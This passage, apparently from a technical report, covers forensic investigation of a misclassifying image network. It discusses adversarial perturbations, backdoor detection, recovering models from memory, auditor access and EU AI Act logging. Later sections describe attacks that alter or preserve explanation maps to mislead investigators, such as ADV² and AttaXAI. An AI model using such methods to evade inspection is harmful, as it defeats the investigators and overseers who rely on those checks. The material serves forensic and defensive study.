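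The missing original matters most when the input was perturbed, because nobody can compute the perturbation without the original. If the classifier takes 224 by 224 pixel colour images and the attacker may have raised or lowered each colour value by one level or left it unchanged, the logged image could have come from up to $3^{150{,}528}$ originals, all of which look alike. Photographing the same tanker again would not recover the original, since movement, light and sensor noise would probably change many pixels by more than the attacker did.

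An investigator with the model could search for a nearby picture that it labels "tanker", but finding one would be little evidence of an attack. Repeated signed steps can make an ordinary network assign almost any class, including the correct one, so the search would also succeed if the network had misclassified an unaltered picture.

The 97% confidence does not help identify the cause either. With two classes, it means the "bus" logit was about 3.5 higher than the other logit. Goodfellow's maxout network was about as confident on FGSM images, and networks can be just as confident on images unlike their training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also train the model to answer confidently. High confidence is evidence for a particular cause only if that cause produces such scores more often than the others do.

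Models designed to estimate uncertainty have not solved this problem. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tried Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible sets of parameters and should be less confident where those sets disagree. The versions they tried also misclassified adversarial examples with high confidence.

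### How storage destroys the evidence

The stored image may differ from the one the classifier received. If the system classifies the raw image and then saves it as a JPEG, compression can remove a small perturbation while leaving the tanker looking the same.

Dziugaite and colleagues measured this on the ImageNet validation images with OverFeat, an early image network. They applied FGSM at three strengths, saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75 and classified them again.

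| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | not given |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points that the attack had removed at the smallest limit, and 8 of 49 at the largest. The researchers added the perturbation after standardising the pixel values, so these limits may not equal one, five and ten grey levels in the saved file. In one example, the network labelled a lizard "agama" with 99% confidence, "rock crab" with 93% after the attack, and "agama" again with 96% after compression.

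They also tested whether any changes of that size would have the same effect. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, lower than with the attack alone. The repair therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes as well as on their size.

Dziugaite and colleagues could not explain the effect, but JPEG's arithmetic suggests a reason. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result. If every pixel in a greyscale block moves up or down by one level, with no regular pattern, the strengths typically change by about 1. At quality 75, the steps in the commonly used table run from 5 to 61, so most strengths round to the same number as before. A perturbation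 of ten levels changes the strengths by about 10, which is more than the smaller steps, so more of it survives.

Saving an image as a JPEG can weaken an attack, even at the highest quality setting. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested this on small colour images and German traffic signs, using FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The attacks' success rates fell most steeply in the first step, from uncompressed images to JPEGs at quality 100. Lowering the quality helped further up to a point, after which errors rose again, possibly because the compression itself was causing misclassifications.

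Resizing has a similar effect. Suppose the log keeps a half-size copy in which each pixel is the average of four. If the signs of the four pixel changes are independent, the changes cancel completely in three out of eight cases, and the average size of the change shrinks to 37.5% of $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is one grey level, most of the remaining changes are half a level, which rounding turns into a full level or zero.

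An investigator who replays the stored copy of the tanker picture may therefore get the right answer, take the error for a passing fault that nobody can reproduce, and close the case. But a correct replay does not prove an attack either, because compression changes the answer for some unaltered pictures, and the operator may have updated the model since the incident.

A wrong answer on replay is equally ambiguous, because attackers can design perturbations that survive JPEG compression, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). If the camera compresses its pictures before the classifier receives them, any perturbation that fooled the classifier had already survived compression. This includes a pattern printed on the tanker, because the camera photographed it.

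Operators can avoid most of this loss by saving the exact array of numbers that enters the network. At one byte per component, the arrays for a million vehicles would take about 150 gigabytes, or four times that if the software uses 32-bit numbers. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the array, takes far less space. Operators can use it to check whether a file is identical to the original input, but nobody can rebuild the input from it.

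### Four tests on the surviving copy

If the operator saved the exact input, an investigator could run it through the same model again, repeat the run with a little random noise added, and try the input on a separately trained model and an earlier version of the original. The table gives the label to expect for each cause, inferred from how that cause works rather than measured.

| Cause | Exact replay | Replay with small noise | Second model | Earlier version |
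|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Wrong | Usually wrong | Often right | Often wrong |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Wrong | Usually wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Perturbed input | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right unless the attack transfers | Often wrong |
| Backdoor | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right unless it shares the tampered data | Right if it predates the backdoor |
| Changed model | Wrong | Usually wrong | Usually right | Right if it predates the change |

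The noise test does little to distinguish between explanations here, because random noise barely changes the logits and "bus" had by far the highest one. The test would detect an answer close to a decision boundary, such as one produced by an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed.

Three pairs of causes remain indistinguishable:

- An ordinary error and a perturbation that does not transfer both give a wrong answer on the original model and its earlier version, and a right one on the second model.
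- Unfamiliar conditions and a perturbation that does transfer can fool all the models.
- A backdoor that arrived with an update looks the same as a harmless mistake in that update.

Telling the cases in each pair apart requires evidence from outside the log entry. For a perturbed input, this could be the camera's recording from before the point of tampering. For a backdoor, it could be other pictures with the same sticker, or the training data. Statistical tests for altered inputs can also help, but their usefulness depends on how common attacks are.

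If the records are sound, none of the five causes explains why an exact replay would give the right answer. The model may have changed since the decision, the saved input may not be the one the model received, or the software may have attached another vehicle's result to this picture. Some systems also give slightly different results on different hardware, though that would rarely change a 97% "bus" result to "tanker".

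### Frameworks for investigating AI failures

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed a branch of digital forensics for AI failures. Its investigators would ask what sequence of events led to a failure, whether it was deliberate, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. The evidence should also be fit for court. US judges consider whether a method has been tested, whether experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate and whether the field accepts it. The table above has no error rates, so it would not meet that standard on its own.

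Baggili and Behzadan list evidence well beyond inputs and outputs, including the training data and its history of changes, the hardware, the application's logs and the model. Hardware matters because cosmic rays can flip bits in memory, which could change the tunnel's model by accident. They also recommend recording internal activations and the probability of every class, whereas the tunnel's log kept only the top one. When the model is hidden, investigators can build a replica from its answers, but Baggili and Behzadan warn that they would then need a way to measure how uncertain their findings are.

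Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the most detailed framework. They divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and set out what each phase can achieve at each level of access. Their invented example is a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

The company that built the model has its weights and training data and traces the behaviour to tampered training examples, which supports a high-confidence conclusion. The financial firm has the logs and shows that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with only inputs and outputs can show that the harm was systematic but not whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs,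 so its confidence is low. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their framework as a starting point that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real cases.

The ranking works better for faults inside a model than for perturbed inputs. The developer of the tunnel's classifier could have every weight and training image but not the original picture of the tanker. The operator, who has less access to the model, is more likely to have the camera's raw recording.

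Their list of possible causes also leaves out perturbed inputs. It covers tampered training data, backdoors, hidden instructions in text, poisoned document stores, jailbreaks, gradual drift, substituted models and harmful behaviour without any attack. Hidden instructions and jailbreaks also act through the input, but an investigator who finds them can usually read them, which is not true of a change of two grey levels. An investigator who worked through this list for the tanker could clear the model of tampering and wrongly conclude there had been no attack.

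Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the "order of volatility" from conventional forensics, which tells investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first:

1. The memory of the graphics processor, including activations
2. The full text or other input assembled for the model
3. Network traffic and calls to other software in progress
4. The host computer's memory
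5. Logs
6. Document stores that the model searches
7. Records of an AI agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. Model weights
9. Training data and the record of how the model was built

The shortest-lived evidence usually survives only if the operator set up recording beforehand, while the developer often keeps the longest-lived evidence. In the tunnel case, the exact pixel array is the shortest-lived and may be lost when the next vehicle arrives. How long the weights last depends on the system. If a model keeps learning after installation, its weights at the moment of the error may last no longer than the pixels.

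Because models change, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and surrounding data that produced it. The tunnel's software could sign a record containing hashes of the weights and the input picture, along with the settings and the output. This would show whether a later replay used the same model and picture, but not whether someone had altered the picture before it reached the software, because the signature would cover the altered version.

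In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) name adversarial inputs as a way to misuse a system, such as a sticker that makes a drone drop its parcel. They set these inputs aside because other researchers had studied them well, and focus instead on systems that users have deliberately trained to do harm.

Their experiments show that a general accuracy test can reveal little about such tampering. They trained 30 small image networks in each of three ways, with one class standing for "drop the parcel". The first group was normal. In the second, the attacker replaced that class's legitimate images with images of a target. In the third, the attacker added the target images but kept the legitimate ones.

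| Training | Error over all classes | Error on legitimate images for "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44% | 40% |
| Target images replace legitimate ones | 44% | 99% |
| Target images added to legitimate ones | 44% | 42% |

Overall accuracy revealed neither attack, and testing the "drop" class separately revealed only the cruder one. To find the other, Schneider and Breitinger compared the internal features that different groups of images activated. Images related to the target shared almost no features with the legitimate ones, although they often triggered the same action. The method requires access to some of the network's internals and a collection of images that includes something like the target. It was demonstrated on networks that misclassified 44% of ordinary images, so its reliability on a good classifier is unknown. For the tunnel case, the method suggests testing many pictures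 of tankers and buses, with and without any unusual marks visible in the logged picture.

### Recovering the model that made the decision

All the replay tests need the model as it was when it made the wrong decision. A copy from the developer may not be enough, because some devices keep training their models after installation. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that recovers the model from a snapshot of a device's memory.

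AiP first searches main memory for the software object that represents the whole model. It follows the object's links to find the shape and location of each layer's parameters, some of which are in the graphics processor's separate memory. It then discards damaged or leftover data, reassembles the layers and runs the model on the investigator's computer. In tests with two common software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, it recovered all 30 models correctly, the largest with about 94 million parameters.

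In the researchers' main scenario, which is close to the tunnel case, a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They simulated an attacker who slipped marked images into the car's training batches so that the network would classify marked images as "speed limit". Combining two networks, four kinds of mark and three rates of tampering gave 24 backdoored models, and they also used eight clean ones. One investigator could only query the model, while the other used AiP to recover it and then ran a test that needs internal access.

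The query-only test missed every backdoor. Its highest anomaly score for the affected class was 2.57, below the 4.0 needed to raise an alarm. The internal test identified the affected class in all 24 backdoored models but also raised four false alarms about other classes. (The paper's text counts 32 backdoors, but its results list 24.) The query-only test took between 41 and 58 hours per model, and the internal test took about an hour and a half. Recovering the model took up to six more hours.

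The comparison covers only one test of each kind, so it does not show that every query-only test would fail. Some of the backdoors barely worked, with marks that changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and a query-only test could be expected to miss those. But the query-only test in this comparison also missed marks that worked more than 98% of the time.

For the tanker, AiP could help show that two of the five causes were unlikely, if the recovered model had no backdoor and matched the version that the developer had tested. A perturbed input normally leaves the weights unchanged, so examining them would not reveal the perturbation. The investigator could replay the picture on the same model, but only if someone had captured the memory in time and the exact picture had survived.

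### How much access an outside investigator needs

Tunnel authorities and accident investigators will often have to rely on what the operator or developer gives them. The closest debate is about audits, which examine a system in general rather than one past decision. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are unreliable for finding adversarial inputs and backdoors, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Queries also test the system as a whole, so an auditor cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the queries in advance can correct the answers without fixing the fault.

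With access to gradients, auditors can search for failures directly and have more ways to explain a particular decision. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard to address the objection that this access would leak trade secrets. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or accept legal duties like those of financial auditors.

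*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because the answers undoubtedly come from the system itself, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Queries also expose fewer secrets, and the same test works on different designs. But the paper accepts that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and may not provide what a legal claim needs. Its main argument is also weaker for past decisions, because the system being queried now may not be the one that let the tanker through.

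Limited access can also lead people to argue about how auditors reached their findings instead of about the system itself. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes many such disputes to low-access audits and argues that better access would avoid them.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model helps auditors with different tasks. An auditor estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently mainly needs more queries and computing power, because the outputs already contain the relevant information. Access to the model's internals reduced the error only slightly.

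A second task resembles checking whether the model really gave the label "bus" for the picture of the tanker. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's answer to a different input. They then trained detectors to spot these swaps in classifiers the detectors had not seen before. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random unswapped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

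When the detector saw only the predicted class, its score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding all the hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11. More queries therefore could not make up for a lack of access to the logit and hidden layers. These classifiers had only five inputs, and the simulated developer chose swaps that were hard to detect, so the results are weak evidence about image networks. An investigator who has the exact model and picture can also settle the question by running the model on the picture.

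More access did not always help. In a third task, detectors trained to recognise one kind of lie by language models scored 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on others, with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lie, extra access lowered the score. A detector for perturbed inputs could have the same weakness if its training examples all came from one attack.

### What the EU AI Act requires

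The EU AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. A classifier that works as a safety component in managing road traffic would probably count as high-risk. (Cars have their own approval rules, so most of these duties would not apply directly to a car's camera.)

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace risky situations. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not set a perturbation limit or require a specific test such as AutoAttack.

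Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A tanker that passed through the tunnel without causing harm would probably not qualify, but a fire there could. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten if someone has died, and within two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule protects the model better than the input, which may have been lost before anyone knew of the incident.

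Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review includes critical infrastructure in the Annex III group, so the earlier date would apply to the tunnel. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also clarifies the scope of a grace period that may benefit systems already on the market.

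It is less clear whether the delay applies to incident reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12, 15 and 19. Article 73, which covers incident reports, is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand.

Even when Article 12 applies, the logs it requires may not contain the evidence needed in the tanker case. It lists input data among the required records only for remote biometric identification, and then only for inputs that led to a match. Providers of other systems largely decide what to log. They might well comply by keeping only a compressed picture, a label and a confidence score.

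## How attacks distort explanations of a decision

An investigator who can run the tunnel's model on the tanker picture will want to know which parts of the picture led to the answer "bus". The usual tool is an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. An attacker who alters the input can change both the label and the map, and can often change one without changing the other.

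### The explanations an analyst would use

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel, $|\partial z_c/\partial x_i|$. Some versions use the class's probability instead. Both gradient saliency and FGSM use a backward pass to compute derivatives with respect to the pixels, but saliency keeps only their sizes and FGSM keeps only their signs.

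A derivative describes only very small changes, so it can be close to zero for a pixel that matters a great deal if the score has levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the actual image:

$$h_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(\bar x + t(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

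The scores add up to the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, in which each channel $k$ holds a coarse grid of activations $A^k_{ij}$. It averages the gradient over the $V$ cells of each channel's grid, uses the result as that channel's weight, and adds up the weighted channels:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad h_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \omega_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

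Enlarged to the size of the picture, the map shows a few soft patches instead of scattered pixels.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with some areas of the picture greyed out, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Exact calculation usually takes too long, so most versions use a sample of combinations.

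| Method | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, integrated gradients | The model, to compute gradients |
| Grad-CAM | The model, including activations and gradients at a late layer |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | New queries to the model |
| TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP) | The decision trees themselves |

None of these methods can work from a log of past inputs and outputs alone. LIME and KernelSHAP need to run new inputs through the version of the model that made the decision.

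Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision even without an attack. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two inputs, which are 0.50 and 0.49, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the first input 0.50 and the second nothing, because the first is larger all along the path between the baseline and the input. SHAP gives them 0.255 and 0.245, because either input alone would produce nearly the whole score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that every method depends on choices such as the baseline or the meaning of an "absent" feature, and that analysts should report those choices with the map.

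### When the attacker changes only the class

Most attackers want a wrong label and do not consider the saliency map. In the simplest model, the map may not change at all. The 784-pixel classifier from the FGSM example has weights of 0.05 or −0.05, so gradient saliency gives every pixel a score of 0.05, both before and after the attack reverses the decision. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the attack lowers each pixel's score by 0.005, a tenth of what a white pixel can contribute. The total falls by 3.92, but the change is spread evenly across the image, so an analyst will find no bright spot that reveals the attack.

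Attacks change the explanation maps of deep networks more strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, used PGD to force random wrong classes on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and compared the maps before and after. They measured intersection over union, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. For two explanation methods, MASK and RTS, the scores were 0.21 and 0.29. If the two highlighted areas are equally large, a score of 0.21 means they share about a third of their area.

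Part of this difference is expected, because the second map explains a different class. The maps also do not always differ this much. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (Ning, Dai and colleagues, 2024), plain PGD left Grad-CAM maps with average overlaps of 0.55 and 0.57 on two ImageNet networks. Zhang and colleagues treat any overlap above 0.5 as plausible, so many of these maps would meet their standard.

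The comparison also requires a map of the unaltered picture. In the tunnel case that picture is missing, so the investigator would have only the map for a tanker labelled "bus", perhaps with the vehicle highlighted. An ordinary confusion between the two vehicles could produce the same map, because this kind of map shows which parts of the picture influenced the label but not how the model interpreted them.

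### Explanations of security alerts

Security analysts often use SHAP explanations to decide which alerts deserve attention. Rajhans and Khawarey measured how attacks meant to change the predicted class affect these explanations, in the July 2026 study that showed that ZOO is weak against decision trees. They used the phishing pages, two collections of ordinary network traffic (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and one of encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). Each record has between 10 and 83 features. They attacked the random forest and XGBoost, and also a small neural network, on which they used FGSM and PGD.

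For the tree models they computed the drift $\bar D(\epsilon)$, the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at each perturbation limit. They then summarised it as an Explainability Stability Index (ESI):

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\epsilon)}{\bar D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon$$

The index is 0.5 if drift grows linearly from zero, and 0 if drift jumps to its final value at once.

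| Data | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than the random forest's, and that an attack too weak to change XGBoost's answers can still greatly change its explanations.

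The index does not establish the second conclusion, because it divides the drift by its own maximum. A value of 0.111 means that drift averaged 89% of its final size across the limits tested, so it appeared early, but the final size could be large or trivial. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index measures the curve's shape and not its height. They give absolute figures only for Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, where drift was about ten times as large for XGBoost as for the random forest. But TreeSHAP measures XGBoost's scores in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities, so the gap has no clear meaning. Square Attack also did change XGBoost's answers.

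The ranking of the two models is also uncertain. With ZOO, the random forest scored higher in all five repetitions on UNSW-NB15, in four on the phishing and encrypted-traffic data, and in three on NF-ToN-IoT. With Square Attack, the order reversed on HIKARI-2021.

On the phishing data, the features with the largest input gradients in the neural network also had the SHAP values that drifted most. Most of the drift occurred in a few features, such as one derived from the length of the address. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore distorts the explanation most at the features the model relies on most.

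### Keeping the class and moving the map

An attacker may also want the right label with a misleading reason. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. They look for the perturbation that changes the map $I$ most, as measured by a function $D$:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\eta)\big) \qquad \text{with the predicted class unchanged}$$

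$D$ can measure how far the scores of the pixels that mattered most have fallen, how far the map's centre of mass has moved, or how concentrated the scores are in a region the attacker has chosen. The attack takes up to 300 signed steps of half a grey level along the gradient of $D$ and clips the result to the limit after each step. Of the images that still have the original label, it keeps the one with the largest $D$.

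The map is built from gradients, so the gradient of $D$ involves second derivatives. These are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation while they build the perturbation, then test the finished image on the original network.

Researchers attacked 512 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 8 grey levels. In one, the network still recognised a lorry, but the area highlighted by the explanation map moved to a cloud above it. The attack worked on all three main explanation methods tested, though integrated gradients resisted it best. Even random changes of 8 levels left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in place. That figure overstates the visible effect, because random changes barely altered the overall shape of the maps, while the attacks visibly moved the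 highlighted areas.

A single signed step was enough to distort another kind of explanation, influence functions, which estimate which training images contributed most to a decision. An investigator might use them to look for tampered training data. Ghorbani and colleagues computed how the influence of the top three training images changed with each pixel of the test image, then took one step of 8 levels to reduce that influence. This is FGSM with influence in place of the loss. In a classifier of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower image, the most influential training images after the attack were pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

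Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced a complete map of their choice. For a target map $h^t$, they minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the attack preserves it. They took each target map from a different, randomly chosen photograph and ran a few thousand steps of gradient descent. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, on VGG-16, an older ImageNet network. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In one demonstration, the map of an ordinary photograph displayed a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated the explanation.

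An attacker does not need gradient access if the system returns a map with every answer. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper present AttaXAI in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). It uses almost the same objective as Dombrowski and colleagues but estimates the gradient from queries. It adds random noise to the current image many times, records the outputs and maps, and moves the image towards the versions that came closest to the goal. They tested it on five explanation methods with 100 pairs of images in each setting, and report that it could make several methods produce a chosen map. The attack used up to 50,000 queries per image, so the operator's log would contain thousands of nearly identical pictures.

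(A model's owner can also train the model itself to give misleading maps, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues, or to mislead LIME and SHAP, but that is a different threat from an altered input.)

### Why the map can move while the output stays still

This happens in the model that outputs the larger of two inputs. Lowering the first input from 0.50 to 0.49 and raising the second from 0.49 to 0.50 leaves the output at 0.50, but gradient saliency and integrated gradients now give all the credit to the second input instead of the first. SHAP's scores change by only 0.01 each, from 0.255 and 0.245 to 0.245 and 0.255.

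Dombrowski and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any image points at right angles to it. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the output unchanged, while the gradient turns as the surface bends. In the two-input model, the surface is a right-angled corner, and the attack steps from one side of it to the other. For a network with smooth units, they prove that the gradient's direction $n$ changes by at most

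$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x, x') \le \beta\,C\,d(x, x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how closely the smooth units imitate ReLUs. As $\beta$ grows, the units' corners sharpen and the bound becomes useless. The distance along a bent surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look identical may be far apart along the surface.

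Ghorbani and colleagues offer a weaker argument based on the number of pixels. They show that, in a model that applies a single nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, a signed step changes the gradient by a proportion that grows with the number of inputs. But this proportion is the same for every pixel, and their maps are scaled to add up to one, so the map for this model would not change at all. To change the map, an attacker needs a model with at least two units that respond to different parts of the image, as in the two-input model.

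### Whether a changed map is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues say that their attacks do not break the explanation methods. Gradient saliency correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one exact image, both before and after the perturbation, so if the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) disagree in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, arguing that an explanation is valid at a point only if it stays roughly constant for nearby inputs.

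Both positions fit the two-input model. Saliency correctly shows that only the larger input affects the output at that instant, but an investigator would be wrong to conclude that the other input was irrelevant, because that input alone would have produced almost the same output. The disagreement is about what the map should show. Someone investigating a past decision usually wants to know what in the picture supported the answer, and a map that changes completely after an invisible change to the picture is poor evidence of that, even if it is an accurate measurement.

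SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added, so the map describes the classifier's behavior around the image rather than at a single point. In the two-input model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the inputs 53% and 47% of the credit before the attack, and 47% and 53% after it. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a faster alternative, which replaces the ReLUs with smooth units of low $\beta$ when computing the map, without changing the classifier. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. Both methods recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and both were much harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly.

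A smoothed map describes the network's average behaviour around the picture, or the behaviour of a slightly different network, rather than the exact calculation that produced the decision. It may also leave out features. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) finds that explanations which hold over a wider range of altered images tend to contain fewer features. Many perturbations work through delicate patterns, so smoothing may remove the pattern the investigator is looking for.

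Averaging over noise can also provide a guarantee. Suppose a method gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 and averages it over normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $d$, no averaged score can change by more than

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds for every possible attack, but it is weak for changes spread over a whole photograph. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it limits the change in a score to 0.5 only if $d$ is below 0.135. Spread evenly over 150,528 components, that is less than a tenth of a grey level each. If every component moves by one full level, the formula allows a score to change from 0 to 1. The real change may be much smaller, but the certificate cannot rule it out.

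Another remedy is to change the network. Ghorbani and colleagues point to earlier findings that networks trained to resist attacks on their predictions are also easier to interpret, which fits the clearer input gradients that adversarial training tends to produce. Such a network relies less on features that an invisible change can reverse, so its map is more likely to highlight something a person can recognise. However, ordinary adversarial training protects the label, and its objective does not require the map to stay the same. It also cannot help an investigator explain a past decision, because retraining produces a different model from the one that made the decision.

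### Changing the class and keeping the map

For someone trying to explain an error, the most misleading result is a wrong label with a map that looks normal. Zhang and colleagues' attack, ADV², aims for this by adding a second term to the targeted attack:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(\theta, x', t) + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h(x)\|^2$$

The first term pushes the image towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps its map close to the original one. Like PGD, the attack follows the sign of the combined gradient and projects the image back into the permitted range. The search was more efficient when it started with several hundred ordinary PGD steps to reach the wrong class before repairing the map.

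They attacked four explanation methods on two networks, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network:

- gradient saliency
- CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM that uses the network's final weights instead of gradients
- RTS, a second network trained to draw the map
- MASK, which searches for the parts of the picture whose removal most lowers the class's probability

ADV² forced the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98, so preserving the explanation map barely reduced the attack's success. On ResNet-50, the overlap with the original map rose from 0.21 under plain PGD to 0.65 for MASK, and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. Average overlap exceeded 0.5 for all four explanation methods, though the gain was smallest for gradient saliency. On a competition-winning skin-cancer classifier, average overlap was above 0.62 for every method.

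An explanation ought to point at the perturbation that caused an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack can still cause an error while leaving the explanation map unchanged, because the map describes only part of what the classifier does. A network with thousands of inputs has many ways to reach a given class, and the attacker needs only one that doesn't change the map.

Ning and colleagues extended the idea to universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once and adds to any picture. They trained a generator network to turn random noise into a perturbation. The network's loss falls as the classifier's output becomes more wrong, up to a threshold. Beyond that, only keeping the explanation maps unchanged lowers it further. The perturbations were equivalent to about 5 grey levels per component. On DenseNet-121, an image classifier, they changed the labels of 76% to 78% of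 ImageNet photographs, depending on the explanation method. Two universal attacks not designed to preserve the maps changed 77% and 78%.

| Images | Explanation method | Map overlap, better of two plain attacks | Map overlap, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CAM | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | RTS | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | CAM | 0.46 | 0.54 |
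| Chest X-rays | Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | RTS | 0.72 | 0.85 |

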